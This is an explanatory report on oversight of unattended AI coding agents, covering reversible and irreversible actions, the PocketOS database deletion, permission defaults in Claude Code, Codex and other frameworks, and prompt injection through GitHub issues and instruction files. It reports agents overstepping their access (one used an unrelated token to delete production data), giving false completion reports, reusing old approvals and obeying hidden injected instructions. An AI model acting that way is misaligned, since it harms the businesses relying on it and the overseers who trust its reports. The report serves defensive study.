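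Developers have more time when they review results, but fatigue may affect these reviews too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. The rise in approval was also small, and the later rate was still far below the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve.

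The routine prompt, then, is probably the least valuable safeguard that an unattended run loses. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed already run without it. But an unattended run also has no developer to correct plans, interrupt mistakes and look at results. In the web shop's night job, nobody was there to read a plan that might have named the live database, or to open the application and see that it was empty.

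A team can restore some of this oversight by approving a plan before the run and inspecting the result afterwards. Nuro, one of the customers in Anthropic's announcement, has research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning. The review protects Nuro's main code because it happens before the changes are added. People reviewing the shop's database in the morning could only have found that the orders were already gone.

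## Which agent actions can be undone?

Whether a review the next morning can still help depends on what the agent did. Agent actions fall into three classes according to what people can still do afterwards:

- Exactly reversible. Somebody can restore the earlier state in full and at little cost. An edit to a committed file belongs here, as long as nothing has used the edited file in the meantime.
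- Compensable. The effect has already reached someone, but a further action can make up for it. A company that refunds the wrong customer can pay the right one and try to recover the money. It can also correct a mistaken email, although people will have read the first version. Database engineers call such a follow-up a compensating transaction.
- Irreversible. Nothing the company does can restore what it lost or make up for it. Deleting data that has no backup is one example, and disclosing a secret is another. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve the customer records that somebody copied with it.

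Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible. For example, a company may be able to rebuild a deleted database from payment records and old emails, but this can take weeks and still leave gaps.

### The same command in different surroundings

The wording of a command doesn't settle its class. Suppose an agent deletes the web shop's database at two in the morning. The result depends on what the database was for and where the copies are:

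| Surroundings | Result of the deletion | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A test database that a script can rebuild | A minute's delay | Exactly reversible |
| A live database whose provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours | The shop is down until somebody undoes the deletion | The data is exactly reversible for 48 hours, but the lost sales are not |
| A live database with a separate backup from midnight and a tested restore | The shop is down for some hours and has to reconstruct two hours of orders | Partly reversible, partly compensable |
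| A live database with its only backups on the same disk | The shop loses its customer and order records | Irreversible |

The second row describes soft deletion, in which the system hides the data immediately and erases it later. Somebody has to notice the deletion before then to recover the data. If an agent deletes a database at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour recovery window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens.

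A backup is separate only if whatever destroyed the original can't also destroy the copy. A copy on the same disk isn't separate, and neither is a copy elsewhere that the agent can erase with its password. Even a separate backup may be incomplete, or useless without a key stored only on the deleted system. Operators can find these problems by doing a test restore before an emergency.

### Where version control stops helping

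Coding frameworks use reversibility to decide which actions can skip a check. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier's review because version control lets a developer see what changed and restore the old file. This is sensible in a coding session, where edits are frequent and checking each one would slow the agent down for little benefit.

However, git can restore only what somebody has committed. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa lists three unrelated users who reported between 25 April and 8 May 2026 that Claude Code had destroyed their uncommitted work with a git command. Git also skips files that a project is set to ignore, which often include passwords and local databases.

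A shell command can affect files well outside the project folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a clean-up command that Claude wrote to remove three project folders. The command ended with `~/`, which stands for the user's home directory, so it also deleted the developer's documents, family photos and stored passwords. Without the passwords, Claude Code could no longer log in. Git might have restored the three folders, but it had no copy of the photos. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it benefits from such stories, but anyone can check what the command does.

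In an unattended run, an edit can also take effect before anybody sees it. If a pipeline releases every change automatically, a shop could send a thousand emails with the wrong template, and restoring the right one wouldn't recall them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, a Friday, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder published a long account on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

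1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a password that programs use. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know that it could also delete storage.
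4. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without any confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Crane, Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules both prohibited what it did. Both were text for the model to follow, and no program enforced them.

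When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model composes such explanations afterward from the conversation.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the later steps: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token had the widest possible access, and the request deleted a production volume immediately. Only Crane reports the staging task, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds.

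### What PocketOS recovered

More than 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane wrote his account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup. That Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

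Railway then recovered the data, as Crane confirmed. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with the bookings its customers had entered or rebuilt in the meantime.

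The reports conflict on several points:

- The date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article, puts Crane's announcement of the recovery on Sunday 26 April and calls this the day after the incident. It was two days after. Tom's Hardware reproduces an announcement dated 27 April, a difference that time zones might explain.
- The duration. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes. They count from the moment the two men made contact, so the database was missing for about two days. Leib's "30 hours" of chaos is the period that Crane's first post covered, which ended before the recovery.
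- The response. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane praised him for acting the moment he found out.
- The backups. Crane says the deletion destroyed them. According to Abdelwahab, it made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failures.
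- The software. Leib calls Cursor Railway's code editor, but Cursor is a separate company's product.

The disagreement about backups matters most to whether the deletion could be undone. If Railway's account is right, the data was recoverable, but the customer had no way to know that or to start the recovery himself. For two days, PocketOS had to act as though the data was gone. A company can't plan or test a restore from a backup it doesn't know about.

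Those disaster backups didn't help another Railway customer soon afterwards. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad wrote that a command inside the database had destroyed the bookings, customer details and financial records of an active business. docrocket-mad didn't say whether an agent ran the command, but cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to do the same. Someone on Railway's forum, who may or may not have worked for the company, replied that Railway could restore a deleted volume but couldn't reverse a command inside a database whose volume was intact. The customer closed the thread while still trying to rebuild the data from the database's own change log.

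Both businesses lost live data on the same platform. One recovered its data because the agent had deleted the whole disk, even though that sounds like the worse accident.

### One change at each step

PocketOS lost its data through a chain of events, and a different change could have broken it at each point:

| Step | Single change | Why it would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix the credential mismatch | End the run when the agent's own credentials fail | The agent never looks for another token |
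| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Keep the token out of every file the agent can read | The agent has nothing to authorise the request with |
| The token permits the deletion | Limit the token to changing domains | Railway's system refuses the request |
| The deletion takes effect at once | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | Crane, who noticed within minutes, can undo it |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Keep a recent copy outside Railway and test the restore | PocketOS restores its own data and loses only the latest bookings |

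The first two changes are less certain than the others because an agent that can't proceed one way may try another, while the last two don't depend on how the agent behaves. Railway has since made the fourth change. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API, which agents and scripts use, deleted immediately. According to Abdelwahab, the API now has the same delay, and Railway also delays deleting backups.

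Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A project token might not have helped, because if Crane needed it to manage domains for the live service, it would have had to work in the live environment, where it might still have been able to delete the volume. A token that could only change domains would have been safer.

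Crane's first demand was a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Programmers discussing the case on Hacker News doubted that a simpler confirmation would have helped. One argued that the agent would have answered yes to an "are you sure?" prompt, and would have sent both requests if deletion had required two. Another described an API he had built that first returns a list of what a request would delete, with a code that approves only that deletion. Seeing the list might lead an agent to reconsider, but the agent can still use the code to approve the deletion itself.

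The same objection applies in part to deletion protection, a setting on some Amazon and Google services that someone has to turn off before deleting a resource. An agent whose credentials allow it to turn off the protection can do so and then delete the resource. A commenter also pointed to a Google option that keeps a database's backups for some days after the database is deleted, which helps even if the agent ignores every warning.

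### Two smaller cases

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) says the agent had been assigned eleven repairs to tools for analysing stock options. The first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which meant deleting the old copy first.

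Deleting a test copy is normally harmless, but this copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a deletion script that avoided symbolic links, a similar kind of shortcut, but not junctions. The script deleted the 7,332 files it was supposed to, then followed the junctions into the live folders.

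The script also deleted most of the git repository's internal data, including the stored versions and the history. Git's list of 7,221 file names survived, but the files' stored contents did not. The rule that project edits can skip review relies on this data, which git keeps by default in a hidden folder inside the project. A remote copy of the repository would have preserved whatever the developer had uploaded, but that might not have been enough, because the script deleted far more files than git listed. Some of the unlisted files were git's own, but recovering the rest would have required an ordinary backup.

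Everything known about this case comes from the developer's post, which he has since taken down. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says only that the deletion "allegedly" happened.

The second case is the Prisma incident of July 2026, in which an agent gave a comparison command the address of a live database instead of a scratch one. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, which draws on the developer's Reddit post, the command was `prisma migrate diff`. A "diff" normally only compares two things, and a rule that looks for words such as "drop" or "truncate" would have let the command through.

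Prisma then rebuilt the emptied database from an outdated folder of migration files, so two tables that weren't in those files no longer existed. The developer recovered some of the data from backups and some from other sources, and had to rebuild and refill the site. Again, the only account comes from the person who lost the data.

In both cases, as at PocketOS, an operation that is safe on a disposable copy reached live data. PocketOS's agent used a token meant for another purpose, but these two agents were working on the tasks their users had given them, with access their users had granted, so hiding stray tokens would not have prevented either loss. A separate backup would have limited both losses, as would a boundary that kept the agents' commands away from the live files or database.

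### Why rare losses can outweigh frequent ones

Expected loss is the number of actions multiplied by the chance that each one goes wrong and by the cost when it does. The following figures are invented, for a web shop whose agent works all year:

| Action | Number per year | Share that go wrong | Cost of each mistake | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a committed file | 100,000 | 2% | £5 | £10,000 |
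| Refund | 2,000 | 1% | £50 | £1,000 |
| Change to the live database, with no usable backup | 100 | 0.1% | £400,000 | £40,000 |

The agent makes 2,000 bad edits a year and destroys the database once every ten years on average. Database changes are only about 0.1% of its actions but account for 78% of the expected loss. The 0.1% figure is plausible, given that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's February sample.

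These numbers also support letting edits skip review. Having a person review each edit for ten seconds would take about 278 hours a year. At £40 an hour, that would be £11,100, more than all the bad edits cost together. A ten-minute review of each database change would cost about £670 in total, and would pay for itself even if it prevented only one database loss in fifty.

A separate backup reduces the expected loss in the third row more than a small improvement in the agent would. Suppose restoring from the backup works 95% of the time, and a successful restore costs £4,000 in lost sales and labour. The average cost of a destroyed database falls from £400,000 to £23,800, and the expected loss per year falls from £40,000 to £2,380. Without a backup, the agent would have to make this mistake about 17 times less often to achieve the same reduction.

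The ranking depends heavily on the 0.1%, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the agent destroyed the database in fewer than one in 4,000 changes, the bad edits would cost more on average. The average also understates the danger to a small company that couldn't survive losing £400,000 once.

The shop can't tell from its own record whether the agent is safe. If each change carries a 0.1% risk of losing the database, the shop has about a 90% chance of getting through a year without losing it, and a 61% chance of getting through five. Even an agent this dangerous would therefore probably go five years without a loss, by which time the team might reasonably have come to trust it.

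## What happens to a permission request when nobody can answer?

In the web shop's night job, the agent tried to push its fix when nobody was there to approve it, and Claude Code refused the call. A framework could also have held the run until somebody answered, ended it, allowed the push, or sent the request to a person elsewhere. Each outcome can cause a different failure:

| Outcome | Effect on the night job | Failure it can produce |
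|---|---|---|
| The run waits | The job stops at the push until somebody answers | The remaining work doesn't happen, and the stalled job may block the next one |
| The framework refuses the call | The agent learns of the refusal and carries on | The task stops half-finished, or the agent reports success anyway |
| The run ends | The job exits with an error | Earlier changes stay in place, and nobody completes or reverses them |
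| The framework allows the call | The code goes out unreviewed | The rule gives no protection on the nights when nobody is watching |
| A remote person gets the request | An engineer's phone shows the prompt | The engineer is asleep, lacks context, or approves after the situation has changed |

When a framework can't complete a check, it either blocks the action (failing closed) or allows it (failing open). Claude Code's auto mode fails closed when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it was supposed to review. Failing closed was the right choice for the push, because a colleague could publish the fix in the morning. It is a worse choice when the blocked action would have repaired something the agent had already broken.

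### Defaults in headless mode

Claude Code now has different defaults for attended and unattended work. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, so a classifier reviews actions and the developer doesn't have to. From version 2.1.302, headless runs and programs built with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for running Claude Code from other software, start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another mode. Claude Code then refuses any call that needs approval, unless the operator has supplied something that approves it.

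Before version 2.1.302, some headless runs could start in auto mode, for example when the operator had turned off telemetry. An upgrade can therefore cause refusals in a job that used to work. Both changes came after version 2.1.114, which Anthropic's *Changelog* dates to 18 April 2026.

A headless run can still wait for an answer if the operator has connected it to a program that handles permission requests, such as one that forwards them to an engineer's phone. The `dontAsk` mode prevents this wait by turning every prompt into a refusal, including prompts forced by an ask rule. Since version 2.1.259, operators can also combine another mode with the setting `--permission-prompts none`. Anthropic says this setting refuses whatever would have prompted, and the model is told that nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry. A headless run with nobody to prompt continues without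 the blocked action even when the classifier reaches its limit for repeated blocks.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, the headless command, `codex exec`, starts in a read-only sandbox, so the agent can inspect a project but can't edit it until the operator grants more access. Codex also refuses to run outside a git repository unless the operator overrides the check.

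For non-interactive runs, OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends the approval setting `never`, which stops Codex from pausing to ask. An attempted edit then fails in a read-only sandbox, but runs without anybody seeing it if the sandbox is set to `danger-full-access`. The page says that the sandbox for `codex exec` "defaults to configuration", which suggests that a settings file on the machine can replace the read-only default. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by naming the sandbox in the command.

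Docker's agent has a `restricted` mode for unattended runs. Docker's *Permissions* explains that the software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and this mode runs the safe calls and refuses the rest. Somebody has to select it, because by default a session runs read-only tools and asks about everything else. In restricted mode, an allow rule still approves a destructive command, and an ask rule set for the session still produces a prompt, so the run can end up waiting for an answer.

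LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK are kits for building any kind of agent, including customer-service agents that never touch code. In their late-2025 versions, both ran the builder's own tools without requesting approval unless the builder had added an approval step. The builder adds one by placing an interrupt in the program in LangGraph, or by marking a tool as needing approval in the Agents SDK. Without that step, there is no permission request, so the tool runs whether or not anyone is available to answer.

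| Framework | Default when nobody is present | What an operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code headless and Agent SDK, version 2.1.302 or later | Refuses calls that need approval | Add allow rules or an approval program, or choose another mode |
| Codex `exec`, documentation of 2026 | Runs commands in a read-only sandbox | Allow edits or full access with `--sandbox` |
| Docker's agent, documentation of 2026 | Runs read-only tools and asks about the rest | Choose `restricted` to refuse instead of asking |
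| LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, late 2025 | Runs the builder's tools without asking | Add an approval step in the program |

### The order of decisions in the Agent SDK

A builder who combines several settings also has to know which one decides first. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic lists six steps. A call moves down the list until one of them settles it:

1. Hooks. A hook is a program that the builder registers to run before a tool call. It can refuse the call, but its approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules that follow.
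2. Deny rules. If a rule matches, Claude Code refuses the call in every mode.
3. Ask rules. If a rule matches, the call goes straight to the callback in step 6, even in the mode that bypasses permission checks. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses it.
4. Permission mode. The `bypassPermissions` mode approves almost everything that gets this far. Manual and `dontAsk` pass the call on.
5. Allow rules. If a rule matches, Claude Code approves the call. Calls that need no permission, such as reading a file in the project folder, also go through here.
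6. Callback. This is a function in the builder's own program, which can ask a person or decide by itself. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the call without running it.

The permission mode takes effect before the allow rules, so an allow list doesn't restrict an agent in bypass mode. Suppose the web shop wants an agent to read the error logs each night and write a summary. The builder sets `allowed_tools=["Read"]`, and sets `permission_mode="bypassPermissions"` to keep the job from stalling at a prompt. Together, the two settings can look like they mean "only reading, and no prompts".

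One night the agent tries to fix an error it has found by requesting the command that resets the database. No hook, deny rule or ask rule matches, so the call reaches step 4, where the bypass mode approves it. Claude Code never checks the allow rules in step 5. The bypass mode approves file edits the same way. The allow list names the tools that need no further approval, so leaving a tool off it doesn't forbid that tool.

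If the builder keeps the list and changes the mode to `dontAsk`, the reset passes step 4, matches nothing in step 5 and fails in step 6. Some other calls still run, including read-only shell commands. If the builder needs the bypass mode for another reason, a deny rule against the shell tool would stop the reset in step 2.

A builder may also wrongly assume that the callback checks every call. If a builder writes a callback that refuses to open any file containing customer addresses, but also puts `Read` on the allow list, Claude Code approves the reads in step 5 and the callback never runs for them. The TypeScript version of the kit warns about this combination when the run starts, but it doesn't block anything and can't detect allow rules that come from a settings file. Anthropic recommends a hook for any check that has to cover every call, because hooks run first.

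### Half-finished tasks and false reports

Refusing a call does not undo the earlier ones. For example, the shop's agent might perform a safer migration in four steps. It takes the website offline, copies the orders into a new table, points the shop at that table and puts the website back online. Allow rules cover the first two steps, but the third needs approval and Claude Code refuses it. If the agent then stops, the shop stays closed until morning, even though every safety setting worked as designed. Ending the run instead of refusing the call would also leave the shop closed.

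The operator can lower this risk by checking, before the agent makes its first change, that it has every permission it will need. The operator can also group the database steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. A transaction can't put the website back online, so the job needs a separate clean-up script that runs even when the agent fails.

The agent should at least report that it didn't finish. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should refrain from acting, if a necessary tool fails and no other path exists, the agent should report the failure and say that it can't complete the task. It may also deliver a partial result if it labels the parts it couldn't verify. An agent that works around the missing tool and presents the result as complete doesn't meet this standard.

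Agents often give false reports when they fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (about 6% of all runs) had a closing message in which the agent claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. Agents made false claims in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

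The telecom figure suggests that an independent check makes a large difference, but Advani cautions that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause. The runs also failed for many reasons besides refused permissions, and newer models have replaced the ones in the sample. An unattended job is probably more like the airline and retail tasks, since nobody sees the result while the agent works.

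An agent can also act on its own false report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a trip but never completed the booking. It said it could see the reservation page without having looked at it, then created two real calendar events with flight times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", which would have made the trip look booked.

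The framework's own signals can be wrong in a similar way. A tool server is a separate program that supplies tools to the agent. If its configuration is invalid, Claude Code skips the server and continues, and the run exits cleanly. When another program captures the output, as a scheduler usually does, the only trace is a field in the run's metadata. If the shop's job depends on a tool server to confirm that last night's backup exists, the job could lose that server, migrate the database anyway and still appear as a success in the scheduler.

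If the operator marks a tool server as required, Codex ends the run with an error when that server doesn't start. Claude Code's final message lists every refused call, so a script can treat a run with refusals as a failure. Neither measure confirms that the agent did the work correctly, so OpenAI's example of an automatic repair job reruns the tests in a separate step after the agent finishes, and proposes the change to the developers only if the tests pass.

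### The verifier tax

A refusal can also use up time and money if the agent keeps trying. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with customer-service tasks for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. In some runs, another copy of the same model acted as a verifier. It examined each action and could refuse it with a reason, and the agent could then try again.

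In its best result, the verifier stopped 94% of the rule-breaking calls. Even so, the agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule. The table compares a plain agent with one whose verifier knew the written rules:

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, plain agent | Completed without a violation, plain agent | Tasks completed, with verifier | Completed without a violation, with verifier |
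|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The plain agents almost never finished safely, and the verifier slightly improved their record in three of the four settings, so refusals do not explain why so few runs finished safely. The number of completed tasks barely changed. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed shop tasks involved a violation despite the high interception rate, because a single missed call makes a run unsafe. Its most common violation was inventing a customer or order number instead of looking it up.

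The "tax" measured is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the plain agent. Unlike the plain agent, they also had a separate planning stage, so the verifier accounts for only part of the increase.

Refusals reduced task completion less than the paper's emphasis on poor recovery suggests. Runs with a refusal and no other error completed the task 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither a refusal nor an error. The rate was 7.7% for runs with both a refusal and a tool error. These rates include unsafe completions, so they measure only whether the agent reached the goal.

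After three refusals in a row, the verifier failed open, and the experiment let the last proposed call through to keep the run going. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and only one of those completed its task. The success rate hardly changed when Sah and colleagues recalculated it as if those runs had ended instead, so bypassing the check gained very little in this experiment.

In one case, an agent tried to change a flight before confirming the customer's identity, and the verifier refused. The agent asked the customer for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the change after the customer replied with the details. An unattended overnight job has nobody to ask, so the same refusal might have ended its useful work.

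Both models are small and far behind current ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, gives the verifier-tax finding its lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study without independent replication. The finding is reasonable evidence that blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent competent, but it provides little evidence about how much refusals would hinder a stronger one.

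Newer models seem to respect refusals well. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, agents carried out none of the denied actions in 300 cases and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. If the cases are independent, that result is still compatible with agents carrying out up to about 1% of denied actions. A rate that high would be a reason for a company with thousands of refusals a month to enforce them outside the model.

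### Asking now and acting later

A framework can avoid both refusing the request and waiting endlessly by using durable pause and resume. The program saves the conversation, the pending call and the work so far to disk, so the process can stop. After a person has reviewed and answered the request, perhaps the next morning, another process continues the run. In late 2025, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK both supported this if the builder had added an approval step.

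If an operator uses SIGTERM, the operating system's usual termination signal, to stop a headless Claude Code run that is waiting at a permission prompt, the prompt stays unanswered and the resumed session continues from there. If a program instead closes the session through the Agent SDK, Claude Code cancels the prompt. Codex can also resume an earlier headless run by its identifier, so an operator can split a job into an investigation and a later repair.

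Remote approval lets a developer answer permission prompts sooner, without returning to their computer. According to Anthropic, they can use its website or mobile app to answer prompts from a session running on their own machine. The app doesn't let them switch that session to auto mode or bypass permissions, so a developer tired of prompts can't turn them all off from a phone.

A remote approver has the same weaknesses as a person at a keyboard, and often less information. A request sent to an engineer's phone should explain the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, because the engineer hasn't watched the run. The best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did this. The request also needs a deadline, after which the framework refuses the call or leaves the run paused. If the framework approves the call automatically at the deadline, the check fails open whenever the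 engineer misses the alert.

Delay creates another problem, because the system can change between the request and the answer. Suppose the shop's agent asks at 2 a.m. to refund £40 for a returned item. At 7 a.m. a support worker refunds the customer by hand. At 8 a.m. the manager reads and approves the agent's request, which was correct when the agent made it, and the customer receives £80 in total. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

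The shop can prevent this by attaching the order's version number to the request. When the manager approves, the program compares that number with the current one before it pays. If the order has changed, the program discards the approval and requests a new one. It has to compare and pay in a single operation, or another refund could still go through between the two steps.

Docker's agent covers part of this problem. If a hook rewrites a call's arguments, the agent checks the rules again, and an earlier approval can't bypass a new request for confirmation. This doesn't help with the £40 refund, because its arguments are the same at 8 a.m. as at 2 a.m. and only the order being refunded has changed. The program that handles the refund has to check the order.

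Resuming can also repeat work. When LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens again. If the step emailed a customer and then asked for approval to pay, the customer gets two emails. The builder can avoid this by placing the email after the approval, or by giving each message a unique identifier that the mail service uses to reject duplicates.

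Agents sometimes reuse an old approval. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that manage a person's affairs over many days, one agent carried out an authorised action on day 6 and received confirmation on day 7. It then tried to use the same authorisation again on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulated system rejected these and similar attempts, 106 in total across 33 runs. Most of the affected tasks involved Gemini models. A live payment service without a duplicate check might have accepted the repeated attempts, so the framework should cancel each approval after one use.

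Agents can also make the opposite error and ask again about an action that was already approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, agents failed to complete seven approved actions, and in at least four of those cases an agent asked for confirmation again. One of these requests was sensible, because the agent had found a price difference. In another of the seven cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange when it continued the work later. A repeated question takes a user only a few seconds to answer in a conversation, but it delays a night job by another day if an engineer reads the requests only once a day.

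For the same reason, a job that asks for three approvals one at a time would take three mornings. A plan that lists all three could get an answer on the first morning, but the state that the last action depends on would have longer to change before the agent reached it. Durable pauses work well for tasks like refunds, where a day's delay does little harm and a program can recheck the order before it pays. They work poorly for the half-finished migration, because the shop stays closed until the approval arrives.

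## Whose text does an unattended agent read?

In a coding session, the developer chooses most of what the agent reads. An unattended agent often starts because a stranger has sent a bug report, an email or a complaint, and it has to read that message to do its job.

Agents in coding sessions also read strangers' text, such as web pages and documentation, but the likely attacker differs. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) compare two kinds of text on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, and visitors' agents read it. An attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users. But anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or feature request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). The maintainers' own agents read these, often with permission to change the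 project.

### How prompt injection works

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a direct prompt injection, the person making the request tries to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read while doing something else. Documentation from the company Findy gives the example of a pull request whose description ends with an instruction for the review agent to approve the change and report nothing. This attack contains no code and works if the agent treats that instruction as part of its task.

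Findy recommends telling the agent to ignore instructions in outside text, but warns that the agent can still follow the attacker's text. The damage then depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read may give a wrong answer, while one that holds customer data and can send email may leak the data.

Even an agent without tools can cause harm if another program acts on its answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes an official GitHub template in which a model summarises new issues. A later step uses this summary and can run commands and change the project's issues. A stranger who influences the summary may therefore influence what that step does.

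### Attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. Most of the items were from June to September 2026. They found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI agents. Two thirds were projects' messages to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items searched.

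This average is a poor guide to the danger to a particular project, because the attackers chose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on repositories owned by six large technology companies, and Google's Gemini CLI project alone received four. In 24 cases, the text addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine attacks named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's published workflow. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or access tokens.

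The census probably undercounts attacks. It covered only hidden text, so it missed any attack written in visible text, and some of its data came from an archive that covers a small part of GitHub. It also can't show how often attackers write to a shop's support address.

In one small case, the owner of a game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player's request for a new command contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The attack could work without any technical flaw if the agent treated a player's request as a specification.

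Nakibly and Babo then tested the 43 attacks on five current models, using simulated tools. Four models carried out none of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight at least in part, and seven of those targeted agents that sort new issues. Teams are also most likely to use a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

An agent that resists an attack can still fail to do the operator's task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, so it left the legitimate task undone in those runs.

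### Instructions in configuration files

Coding frameworks load some of a project's files before the agent starts its task. Some are instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the framework presents to the model as guidance from the operator. Others contain settings that the framework acts on itself, such as the command that starts a tool server. An attacker who controls such a setting doesn't need to influence the model, because the framework can start the harmful program before the model receives any input.

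In a coding session, trusting configuration files is usually reasonable because the developer's own team wrote them. But an automated review job downloads the proposed change, including any configuration file the contributor has added, so contributors can write instructions for the agent that reviews their code.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested this in real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. They placed identical instructions first in the description of a pull request and then in an instruction file. In ten of 14 comparisons, the instruction file worked and the description failed. Their results for five of the nine models show how different the two routes can be:

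| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
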